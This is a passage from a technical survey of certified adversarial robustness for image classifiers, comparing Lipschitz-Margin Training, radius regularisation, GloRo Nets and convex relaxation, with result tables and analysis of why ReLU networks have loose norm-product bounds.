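Both derivatives shrink as Q goes to zero. If every gap is 10 in the example, with L = 4 and ε = 0.3, Q is about 0.0005, so the image has almost no influence on the norms or the margin. By contrast, the gradient of an explicit norm penalty does not depend on whether the images already have certificates.

When Q is not small, the gradient pushes the weights towards any change that lowers √2·ε·L by more than it lowers the average of the gaps weighted by q_j. Reducing a layer's norm in a direction that contributes nothing to the gaps helps without making either quantity worse, as does raising the gaps by turning the weights towards more useful features without increasing any norm. Most changes affect both quantities, and their net effect depends on the slack g_j − √2·ε·L, the amount by which the gap to class j exceeds the shift.

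Multiplying the last layer by a factor slightly above 1 changes the loss in proportion to −Σ q_j·(g_j − √2·ε·L). If the input has a certificate at ε, every slack g_j − √2·ε·L is positive, so larger weights lower the loss. In the example at ε = 0.3, doubling the last layer lowers the loss from 0.78 to 0.56. Training on such an input raises the margin and the norm product together, without enlarging the certified radius.

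When the gaps that most affect the loss are smaller than the shift, smaller weights lower the loss. At ε = 0.4, the worst-case logits are (3.0, 3.26, 2.76) and the loss is 1.13. Doubling the last layer raises the loss to 1.20, and halving it lowers the loss to 1.11. Shrinking the weights reduces the margin in proportion to the norms, so the radius again stays the same.

In the intermediate case, an input has only one serious competing class, and the gap between the correct class and that class equals the shift. Rescaling then has no first-order effect on the loss, but Q is about one half, so the gradient is still strong. A gradient step can lower the loss only by improving the ratio of margin to norm product. Images near the edge of certification therefore contribute most to enlarging the radii.

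Too large an ε can make training drift towards a constant function, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out, and the same calculation shows why. A network that gives all three classes equal scores everywhere has L = 0 and a loss of log 3, or 1.10, lower than the 1.13 in the example. If most training images cannot be certified at that ε, shrinking all the weights is the easiest way to lower the average loss.

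### Results with worst-case logits

The small network whose median certified radius rose from about 0.01 to 1.02 showed a large improvement in absolute terms. An attack on the normally trained version typically found adversarial examples at a distance of 0.97, and half of the new network's certificates extended beyond that distance.

Training also made the bound more accurate. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the bound was about 40 times the global Lipschitz constant in the ordinary network and 1.4 times in theirs. The loss contains the bound, so training can lower the loss by bringing the bound closer to the Lipschitz constant as well as by reducing the constant.

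They then compared their method with explicit norm penalties on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under Carlini and Wagner's attack, with 100 steps and no random restarts, at three perturbation sizes.

| Perturbation size | Lipschitz-Margin Training | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval penalty | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
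| 0.2 | 86.9 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 17.9 | 21.0 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

On this network, the two norm penalties did no better than plain weight decay, with differences of about one to three points. Lipschitz-Margin Training lost two points of clean accuracy but was far harder to attack. It also certified more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.029, far more than any of the other methods.

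Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Their loss enlarges the margins and counts batch normalisation's multipliers as part of the norm. The penalties act only on the weight matrices, and batch normalisation then undoes the reduction in norm. The networks differ in both respects, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

The certificates were still small. After some architectural changes, and with training at ε = 0.1, the median certified radius rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%. These were strong results in 2018 for a network of that size.

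### Regularising the radius itself

Fazlyab and colleagues took the other route and put a lower bound on the radius into the loss. For a correctly classified input with true class t, the bound is

R = the minimum of g_j / L_tj over all classes j other than t,

where L_tj bounds the Lipschitz constant of the gap between classes t and j. Rescaling the last layer multiplies g_j and L_tj alike, so R does not change.

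The minimum depends on only one rival at a time and has no derivative where two rivals tie. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore replace it by a smooth version,

R_soft = −(1/τ) · log Σ exp(−τ·g_j / L_tj),

which includes all the rivals. It never exceeds R, and with C classes it is at most log(C − 1)/τ lower. The training objective is cross-entropy minus λ·R_soft, with the second term active only for correctly classified inputs whose R is at most a chosen limit r₀. Beyond that limit, an input earns nothing for a larger radius. For CIFAR-10 they set r₀ to 0.2, a little above the test radius of 0.141.

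An overestimate of L_tj would make training flatten the network more than necessary, so they also developed a tighter bound, called LipLT. It uses the fact that ReLU never decreases. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, a linear part plus a part with Lipschitz constant 1/2. For two layers with ReLU between them, separating these parts gives the bound

½·‖W₂W₁‖ + ½·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖,

which is never larger than the norm product. Recall the two matrices that each have norm 3 and undo each other's stretching. Their norm product is 9 and the norm of W₂W₁ is 1, so LipLT gives 5. The true constant, with ReLU between them, is 1.

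The layers of a deeper network can be split into consecutive blocks in several ways. For each split, multiply the matrices within each block, then take the product of the blocks' norms. For a plain ReLU network, LipLT equals the average of these products over all possible splits, and the norm product is the case where every layer is its own block. The number of splits doubles with each added layer, but a recursion avoids listing them. Power iteration can find each block's norm by passing a vector through its layers in turn, without multiplying the matrices. On a graphics processor, the running time grows roughly linearly with depth.

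On the MNIST network, √2 times the norm product averaged 2,760, while LipLT applied to each pair of classes gave a much tighter bound of 64.

The next table compares the resulting accuracies, in per cent, with those that Leino and colleagues reported for the plain norm product. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The networks are similar in size, but Fazlyab and colleagues used ReLU and Leino and colleagues used MaxMin.

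| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Leino and colleagues | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Leino and colleagues | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Leino and colleagues | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

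The CIFAR-10 result was a real improvement in 2023 and slightly exceeded the certified accuracy of some much larger networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers. On MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues claim a lead of 7.5 points over earlier methods, but they list the method of Leino and colleagues at 50.1%, while its original publication reported 62.8%. Against that figure, the lead is 0.6 points. They describe their Tiny-ImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, although it is more than four points lower. The dataset's 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, too many for the full method, so they used LipLT up to the last layer and a plain norm for the rest.

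Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the tighter bound. Replacing LipLT with the plain norm product lowered certified accuracy from 64.2% to 54.7%. Replacing the smooth minimum with the exact one lowered it by 1.5 points, and using one constant for the whole network instead of one per pair lowered it by 1.0. Each figure comes from a single training run. These results are no evidence that regularising the radius is better in itself than training on worst-case logits.

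The method was also sensitive to λ. On CIFAR-10, λ = 15 gave the 64.2%, while λ = 5 gave a certified accuracy of zero, with 82.9% clean accuracy and 73.6% under PGD. A possible explanation, from the formula, is that the regulariser hardly reduces L_tj once it is large. With a gap of 2, reducing L_tj from 4 to 3 raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.67, but reducing it from 4,000 to 3,999 raises it by only about a ten-millionth. On worst-case logits, both reductions lower the shift by the same amount.

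Fazlyab and colleagues' experience with warm-up fits this explanation. Without a few epochs of ordinary training first, the network learned poorly or not at all. But the constants grow during warm-up, and a long warm-up could prevent the robust training from ever working.

### What holds after training

An explicit norm penalty guarantees no particular value for the norms. They settle wherever the pull of the penalty balances that of the classification loss. The Parseval penalty at least has a known target, but small deviations add up: if 16 layers each end at 1.05 instead of 1, the norm product is 2.2. Projection does guarantee its cap, provided that the norm estimate is not too low. With c = 1 and no other layers that stretch their input, every certified radius is at least the margin divided by √2. Nothing in the cap ensures that the margin is large. (Layers that are exactly orthogonal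 by construction need no projection.)

When a network is trained on worst-case logits, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) on an image means that the true class has more than half of the softmax probability and hence the highest worst-case logit, so the image has a certificate at ε. An average loss of 0.20 therefore means that at most 29% of the training images are misclassified or uncertified, again provided that L is not an underestimate. The radius bound of Fazlyab and colleagues is valid for any weights, but their objective does not guarantee that it exceeds ε for any particular image.

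The certificate for a new image depends only on the trained network's norms and the image's margin, so certificates are equally valid whether the network was trained with a penalty or on worst-case logits. The training method affects how large the certificates are and how many inputs receive one at the chosen radius.

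## Globally-robust networks

Lipschitz-Margin Training changes only the loss, so users of the trained network have to compute each certified radius separately and decide what to do when it is too small. Leino and colleagues build that decision into the network. Their GloRo Net (globally-robust network) has an extra output, ⊥, in addition to one for each class. This output gets the highest score whenever the Lipschitz bound is too large to certify the prediction at a chosen radius ε. Training a GloRo Net with an ordinary classification loss therefore also trains it to make certifiable predictions.

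### Local and global robustness

Whether a classifier is ε-robust at an input depends only on the ball around that input, so Leino and colleagues call this property local robustness. No useful classifier has it everywhere, but a global version becomes possible if the classifier may also answer ⊥, meaning "cannot certify". A classifier F is ε-globally robust if every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ at most ε apart satisfies

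F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

If a classifier is ε-globally robust, two inputs with different classes must be more than ε apart, and a strip where the classifier outputs ⊥ separates their regions. For example, a classifier that labels numbers below −0.15 "negative", numbers above 0.15 "positive" and those in between ⊥ is 0.3-globally robust, because any negative number it labels "negative" is more than 0.3 away from any it labels "positive".

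A classifier that always answers ⊥ also meets the definition, so global robustness is useful only when combined with accuracy. Ideally, the strip of inputs labelled ⊥ contains no real images.

In principle, one can make a classifier globally robust by running any certifier on every input and returning ⊥ when certification fails. Leino and colleagues point out that most certifiers of the time took orders of magnitude longer than the prediction, even on small networks. Computing a Lipschitz bound in advance reduces the check to a few additions and comparisons, which can be part of the network.

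### The score of ⊥

Let yᵢ be the score of class i at the input x, let j be the predicted class, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score of class i alone. Inside the ball of radius ε, the score of a rival class i can rise by at most Kᵢ·ε, and that of the predicted class can fall by at most K_j·ε. The first version of the extra score assumes that both happen at once:

y⊥ = the maximum of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + K_j)·ε over all classes i other than j.

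The network then predicts whichever of its outputs is highest, including ⊥.

In the running example, the scores are (3.0, 1.0, 0.5), the network's Lipschitz bound is 4 and ε is 0.3. A bound on the whole score vector also bounds each single score, so every Kᵢ is 4. The second-highest score gives y⊥ = 1.0 + (4 + 4) × 0.3 = 3.4. This exceeds 3.0, so the network outputs ⊥, even though the certified radius of 0.354 is larger than ε.

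Bounding the two scores separately is looser than necessary, so Leino and colleagues also define a version that bounds their difference directly. Let Kᵢⱼ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of yⱼ − yᵢ. Then

y⊥ = the maximum of yᵢ + Kᵢⱼ·ε over all classes i other than j.

As shown earlier, √2 times the network's bound is a valid choice for every Kᵢⱼ. In the example, this gives 1.0 + 1.414 × 4 × 0.3 = 2.70, which is below 3.0, so the network predicts the first class and certifies that prediction.

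The last layer's weights give a separate constant for each pair of classes, so the class with the second-highest score may not be the one that determines y⊥. Suppose the constant is 3.0 for the first and second classes and 5.6 for the first and third. The second class contributes 1.0 + 0.90 = 1.90, but the third contributes 0.5 + 1.68 = 2.18, because the gap between its score and the first class's can close faster.

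### Why any other answer is robust

The proof for the tighter version takes a few lines. Suppose that the GloRo Net's answer at x is not ⊥. The score y⊥ is at least as high as the score of every class except j, so only class j can have beaten it. Hence the GloRo Net gives the same answer as the original network, and for every other class i

yⱼ > y⊥ ≥ yᵢ + Kᵢⱼ·ε.

The gap yⱼ − yᵢ is therefore larger than Kᵢⱼ·ε, the most it can change within the ball, so class j keeps the highest class score there. The argument also works for local bounds if each bound holds throughout the ball.

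A GloRo Net built with radius ε/2 is globally robust at radius ε, meaning that any two inputs x₁ and x₂ at most ε apart get the same class if neither gets the answer ⊥. Their midpoint is at most ε/2 from each, so the certificates at x₁ and x₂ guarantee that the original network assigns the midpoint the same class as both inputs. The two inputs therefore have the same class, even if the GloRo Net would answer ⊥ at the midpoint. For example, a network that certifies at 36/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, is globally robust at 72/255.

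### Forcing the network to abstain

Global robustness prevents a small perturbation from changing one class to another, but an attacker may still be able to change a class to ⊥. If an input has certified radius r, a perturbation of length δ can lower the radius by at most δ, because it lowers each gap by at most Kᵢⱼ·δ. The network therefore still returns a class as long as δ is below r − ε. In the example, that is only 0.354 − 0.3 = 0.054. To guarantee that the network returns a class under every perturbation of length up to ε, the input needs a certified radius above 2ε.

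Certified accuracy counts the original test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies. If an attack of size ε alters one of these images, the original network still classifies it correctly, but the GloRo Net may answer ⊥, in which case a user who sees only the altered image gets no prediction.

An attacker who can change the training objective or poison the training data can do more damage. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes how such an attacker can plant backdoors that make a certifier abstain. It recommends avoiding abstention where possible and otherwise guaranteeing a limit on how often an attacker can force it. The bound r − ε protects individual inputs but does not limit the overall abstention rate, because malicious training can leave most inputs with a radius barely above ε.

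### Training with a class that is never correct

To train a GloRo Net, Leino and colleagues append a zero to the label vector of every training image, which marks ⊥ as a wrong answer, and minimise cross-entropy over all the outputs. With t the true class, the loss for one image is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y_t) + exp(y⊥ − y_t)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The only new term is the last one, through which the gradient reaches the weight norms.

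In the example with y⊥ = 2.70, the loss is 0.67, compared with 0.20 for cross-entropy without ⊥ and 0.78 for Lipschitz-Margin Training. As with Lipschitz-Margin Training, a loss below log 2 means that the image's prediction is correct and certified.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-Margin Training raises the score of every wrong class, whereas a GloRo Net keeps the original scores and only adds ⊥. The effect of this difference grows with the number of classes. Suppose an image has 199 wrong classes, all scoring 5.0 below the correct one, and the shift is again 1.70. The certified radius is then 0.88, almost three times ε. In Lipschitz-Margin Training, the 199 raised scores together still receive 88% of the softmax probability, so the loss pushes strongly for a smaller Lipschitz bound. In the GloRo Net, ⊥ receives 1.5%, and the push is 57 times weaker. Leino and colleagues make the same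 point in general terms, that their loss does not penalise a network for decision boundaries that are far from the image.

The methods also differ on misclassified images, because Leino and colleagues measure the margin from the predicted class and Tsuzuku and colleagues from the true one. If the scores in the example are (1.0, 3.0, 0.5) and the first class is correct, the network predicts the second class. The highest rival of the predicted class is then the true class, so y⊥ is 1.0 + 1.70 = 2.70. Raising the true score raises y⊥ equally, so the last term in the loss shrinks only if the Lipschitz bound does, and correcting the prediction is left to the other terms. The loss is 2.67, compared with 3.80 for Lipschitz-Margin Training.

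The GloRo loss is therefore not an upper bound on the cross-entropy at the worst point in the ball, unlike the loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues. If the Lipschitz bound is tight, an attack on the misclassified image could widen the wrong class's lead from 2.0 to 3.70 and raise the ordinary cross-entropy above 3.7. The GloRo loss limits how many images lack a correct, certified prediction, but not how confident the network's errors can become.

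### A loss with two terms

Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method that weighs correct predictions against stable ones:

loss = cross-entropy without ⊥ + λ · (KL divergence between the outputs with and without ⊥).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. TRADES uses it to compare the outputs at an image with those at a perturbed image found by an attack, but the attack underestimates the worst case. The GloRo version replaces the attack with ⊥, which overestimates the worst case.

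The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order Leino and colleagues use, it is infinite under the usual definition, because the network without ⊥ gives ⊥ zero probability. In the opposite order, it is −log(1 − q), where q is the softmax probability of ⊥, because adding ⊥ multiplies the probability of every other class by 1 − q. Adding ⊥ also raises the cross-entropy by exactly this amount. With λ = 1, the two-term loss would then be the plain GloRo loss, and λ would set how heavily an answer of ⊥ counts. In the example, q is 0.38, and the terms are 0.20 and 0.47, which again add up to 0.67.

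The second term does not involve the true class, so it rewards certificates for wrong predictions as much as for right ones. Only the first term trains the network to predict correctly. For networks with ReLU, the two-term loss raised certified accuracy by up to 2.4 percentage points over plain cross-entropy, but it lowered clean accuracy on most of the tests.

### The convex-relaxation baseline

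The main experiments compare GloRo Nets with two certified training methods that earlier papers had found to give the best certified accuracy for Euclidean perturbations. One, BCP, uses local Lipschitz bounds. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) introduced the other, which does not use Lipschitz constants, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended it to larger networks.

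To find out whether an attacker can turn class t into class i, this method looks for the point in the ball where the score of t exceeds that of i by the least. Since an exact search is infeasible for large networks, the method solves an easier problem whose answer is never too optimistic:

1. Bound the input of each neuron from below and above, by ℓ and u, over all points in the ball.
2. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero throughout the ball, so it is linear there.
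3. Otherwise, replace the bent graph of the ReLU by the triangle that encloses it between ℓ and u.
4. Compute a lower bound on the smallest gap that this relaxed network allows.

If a neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 3, for example, the top edge of the triangle is the line 0.75·(z + 1). When z is zero, the relaxed neuron may output anything from 0 to 0.75, although the real one outputs zero. Allowing these extra outputs can only make the smallest gap smaller, so a positive result proves robustness against class i.

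The relaxed problem is a linear program, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a lower bound. Wong and colleagues compute a feasible dual solution without a solver, by running a second network backwards from the scores to the input. This network uses the transposed weight matrices and multiplies by 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ) where the original network has a ReLU. Training then minimises the classification loss on the bounds instead of on the scores.

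The triangles depend on the image, so this method accounts for which neurons can switch on or off near that image, unlike the norm product. But every neuron needs its own bounds for every image, and in the worst case computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong and colleagues reduced this to linear growth during training by passing a fixed number of random vectors through the backward network and estimating the required sums from the results. They designed this mainly for perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel value. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they lowered the proven bound on the error rate from 80% to 36.4%. The experiments here use the Euclidean version.

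### Accuracy

Leino and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with MaxMin activations. The MNIST network for ε = 1.58 had four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Both layouts came from earlier work. For Tiny-ImageNet, they used the BCP layout but removed one convolutional and one fully connected layer, which did not lower certified accuracy. They used the two-term loss with λ = 1.5 for MNIST and 1.2 for CIFAR-10, and increased λ from 1.2 to 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. For all three datasets, they raised ε from near zero to its full value over the first half of training. The full value for MNIST was 1.74, slightly above the test radius of 1.58.

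The table gives the accuracies in per cent. Memory limits prevented the convex-relaxation method from running on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset and ε | Training method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo Net | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Convex relaxation | 88.1 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | BCP | 92.4 | 65.8 | 47.9 |
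| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo Net | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Convex relaxation | 60.1 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Ordinary | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo Net | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | BCP | 28.8 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

These figures are from 2021, and later networks have far surpassed them. Tobler and colleagues, for example, cite a certified accuracy of 78.1% for CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

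GloRo Nets had higher certified accuracy than both baselines on all three datasets, by 2 to 15 points. On MNIST at the smaller radius of 0.3, the lead was narrower, with 95.7% compared with 94.0% for convex relaxation and 84.7% for BCP. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo Net left 10.8 points of its PGD accuracy uncertified, compared with 5.3 points for the convex relaxation network. Despite this looser bound, the GloRo Net led because its clean accuracy was much higher, at 77.0% compared with 60.1%.

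The claim to the highest certified accuracy of any deterministic method holds for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. Leino and colleagues include a wider comparison in their appendix, where two methods with 1-Lipschitz layers reach 58.7% and 59.1% on CIFAR-10, just above the GloRo Net's 58.4%. One of them also reached 56.7% on MNIST at ε = 1.58, which reduces the GloRo Net's lead from 15 points to 6. Leino and colleagues learned of the first method only after finishing their experiments, and the second appeared at the same time as theirs.

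The same comparison lists Lipschitz-Margin Training at 40.6% on MNIST and 38.1% on CIFAR-10, more than 20 points below GloRo Nets on both. Part of this difference comes from the activation function, but a GloRo Net with ReLU and plain cross-entropy still certified 49.3% on CIFAR-10. The new loss probably accounts for much of the remaining 11 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the figures come from different papers, which used different networks and data augmentation, and Leino and colleagues call it approximate.

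They also chose the training settings that gave the best certified accuracy, and describe no separate validation set for this. If they used the test images, the results are somewhat inflated, though hardly by enough to explain leads of 7 or 15 points.

The CIFAR-10 network abstains often. It answers ⊥ on at least 18.6% of the test images, which it classifies correctly but cannot certify. If it also abstained on every misclassified image, the share would reach its upper limit of 41.6%, but some misclassified images get a certificate for the wrong class. Tobler and colleagues measured how often this happens with a GloRo-trained network for Fashion MNIST. At ε = 0.25, their verified certifier certified 83.65% of the test images, but only 79.54% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in twenty was for the wrong class.

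### Training time, memory and certification

In the next table, total training time is the product of the two columns before it. Memory is peak memory use divided by the number of images in a batch.

| Dataset | Training method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total time | Memory per image (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.8 | 115 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo Net | 6.9 | 800 | 1.5 hours | 3.6 |
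| CIFAR-10 | Convex relaxation | 516.8 | 60 | 8.6 hours | 100.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BCP | 47.5 | 200 | 2.6 hours | 12.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 10.7 | 58 | 10 minutes | 6.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo Net | 40.3 | 800 | 9.0 hours | 10.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BCP | 798.8 | 102 | 22.6 hours | 715.2 |

Leino and colleagues describe the cost as close to that of ordinary training. This is fair for memory, which rose by about half. An epoch, however, took almost four times as long, and the GloRo Nets needed many more epochs, so training on CIFAR-10 took 27 times as long in total. They also state that the total time was at most half that of BCP. That is true for Tiny-ImageNet and both MNIST tests, but for CIFAR-10 the share was 58%. The most important saving is in memory on Tiny-ImageNet, where BCP needed almost 70 times as much per image. (The convex-relaxation times come from a different graphics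 card, and both baselines ran in a different software framework, so small differences mean little.)

The advantage is larger after training. The GloRo Net certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, using 1.8 MB per image. BCP needed 5.8 seconds and 19.1 MB, convex relaxation needed 42 minutes and 1,437.5 MB, and randomised smoothing needed more than ten hours. The GloRo figure excludes computing the norms, which is done once.

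## How much a global bound gives away

GloRo Nets certify quickly because they use the same Lipschitz bound everywhere. This bound can be too large for a particular input because the network is steeper elsewhere and because the norm product exceeds even the global Lipschitz constant. These two overestimates multiply, so if the global constant is three times the local one and the norm product is twice the global constant, the certified radius is a sixth of what the local constant would give.

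A function of one variable shows the difference between local and global Lipschitz constants. Let f(x) = x between −2 and 2, let its slope be 100 outside that range, and let the sign of f(x) decide the class. The margin is then |f(x)|, and a prediction is certified at radius ε if its margin exceeds ε times the Lipschitz constant. At x = 1 the margin is 1. For ε = 0.5, the local constant is 1, so the margin only has to exceed 0.5 and the prediction is certified. With the global constant of 100, the margin would have to exceed 50, so certification fails even though the steep parts of f lie outside the ball.

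### A global constant is enough in principle

The function g(x) = 2x gives every number the same class as f does, and its slope is 2 everywhere. At x = 1 its margin is 2, and a certificate at ε = 0.5 requires a margin of only 1, so the global constant now suffices. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever a classifier certifies every point in a finite set S at radius ε with local constants, a replacement like g exists that gives those points the same classes and certifies them all at ε with its global constant.

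For two classes, the construction goes as follows:

1. Note that any two points in S with different classes are more than 2ε apart, by the same midpoint argument as for global robustness.
2. Divide the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each point in S. A point's cell contains the inputs that are closer to it than to any other point in S.
3. Let B be the set of all cell walls between points with different classes.
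4. Define g(x) as the distance from x to B, divided by ε, with a plus sign in the cells of one class and a minus sign in those of the other.

Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to B by at most that much, and g passes through zero at B, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. A certificate at ε therefore requires a margin above 1. Any location on a wall in B is equally far from the two points whose cells meet there. Those points are more than 2ε apart, so the wall is more than ε from both, and no other point in S is closer. Every point in S thus has a margin above 1. (One line of the published proof has ε where it needs the 2ε from step 1, but the theorem holds.)

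Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already proved a similar result directly from the distances between images. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and robustly at any radius below c/2. They found that 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images at least 4.58. A suitable function could therefore certify 95% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of almost 2.29, about 16 times the usual radius of 36/255.

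Neither result shows that a network of a given size can represent such a function or that training would find it, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Their g assigns each input the class of the nearest point in S, so constructing it requires knowing all those points and their classes. Huster and colleagues expect their own function to generalise poorly to new images. The network may also need to be larger. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) recounts Bubeck and Sellke's proof that fitting data accurately with a small Lipschitz constant takes many more parameters than fitting it without that limit. Even if a network represented g, its norm product could be far above the Lipschitz constant of g.

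The theorem answers one objection to global bounds by showing that, for any finite dataset, some function with a global Lipschitz constant can match the best certified accuracy achievable with local constants.

### Why the norm product is too large for ReLU networks

Huster and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST, adding a penalty on the product of the two layers' norms to the loss. The penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the radii. The radii remained far below what the distances between the images would allow, and adding layers helped only slightly.

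The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests underfitting. Huster and colleagues concluded that the networks could not represent better functions within the limit on their norms. The penalty may also have contributed, since Leino and colleagues later got much better results on MNIST by putting the same kind of bound inside the classification loss.

Huster and colleagues explain the limit by following the output of a ReLU network along a straight line through the input space. The slope changes wherever a ReLU switches on or off. They add up the sizes of these changes, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, and prove that the total is at most twice the norm product. The function |x| has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so its total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU network that computes it must have a norm product of at least 2, although the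 Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The sine function also has constant 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no ReLU network with a finite norm product can follow it along the whole line.

This proof measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so the operator norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Huster and colleagues extend the proof to Euclidean distance by claiming, incorrectly, that the spectral norm never exceeds this row sum. The 2×1 matrix with entries 1 and −1 is a counterexample, because its largest row sum is 1 but its spectral norm is √2.

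For |x| and one hidden layer, the Euclidean case has a short proof of its own. Suppose hidden unit i computes ReLU(wᵢ·x), without a bias, and the output layer multiplies the result by aᵢ. At x = 0, this unit changes the slope of the output by aᵢ·|wᵢ|. The slope of |x| rises by 2 there, so

2 = Σ aᵢ·|wᵢ| ≤ ‖a‖ · ‖w‖

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The lengths ‖w‖ and ‖a‖ are the spectral norms of the two layers, so their product is at least 2. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) attains this value, with a norm of √2 for each layer. Its two hidden units are never on together, but the norm product has to allow for both at once. Biases would not help, because they only move the bend of a unit away from zero, where it contributes nothing to the bend of |x|.

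MaxMin removes the excess. The first layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which MaxMin sorts into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second layer then subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, giving |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product of their norms equals the true Lipschitz constant. For x = −3, the pair is (−2.12, 2.12), sorting gives (2.12, −2.12), and the output is 3.

The difference grows with depth. A network that takes an absolute value five times, subtracting a constant before each, still has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its norm product is 32 if it is built from the ReLU version above, but only 1 if it is built from the MaxMin version.

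Huster and colleagues also tried bounding the two layers together, using the largest norm over all on/off patterns of the hidden units. For the ReLU network that computes |x|, this bound is exactly 1. On MNIST, using it as the penalty gave better certificates than using the norm product, but the bound can still be loose because it includes patterns that no input produces.

### Gradient norm preservation

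*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* traces the problem with ReLU to the gradient. A certified radius equals the actual distance to the decision boundary only if the margin shrinks at the full rate the bound allows along the whole straight line to the nearest boundary point. Backpropagation computes the margin's gradient by passing a vector backwards through the network. Each linear layer can multiply the vector's length by at most the layer's norm, so the margin can shrink at a rate equal to the product of the norms only if every layer stretches the vector fully and no activation shortens it.

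During backpropagation, ReLU sets the gradient's entries to zero at units that are off, which shortens the gradient if any of those entries were nonzero. MaxMin leaves the gradient's length unchanged, a property called gradient norm preservation.

The same paper considers networks with a single output, ReLU activations and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1. It proves that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the function it computes is linear. No such network can therefore compute |x|, however deep it is, because |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear. In experiments, ReLU networks with limited norms kept most of their units switched on, which preserved the gradient but left them less able to represent nonlinear functions.

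The weight matrices also matter, because a layer with singular values 1 and 0.2 has norm 1 but shortens any vector not entirely in the direction of the larger value. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* shows that if a network with norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each matrix with another whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

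It also proves that GroupSort networks, under suitable limits on their weights, can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired. Leino describes this as a conjecture for networks with MaxMin and orthonormal layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the GroupSort proof sets no limit on the number of layers, and that nobody had yet proved the result for a fixed depth.

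Another remedy, besides sorting, is to learn the activation function. Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, train it along with the weights, as a piecewise linear curve whose slope stays between −1 and 1. They report results that compare well with those of other networks of Lipschitz constant 1. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) proves that three linear pieces are enough for such a curve to be as expressive as any activation that acts on each value separately. It also extends the negative result for ReLU to all p-norms, a family of distance measures that includes the Euclidean distance and the largest coordinate change.

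### Corners in the decision boundary

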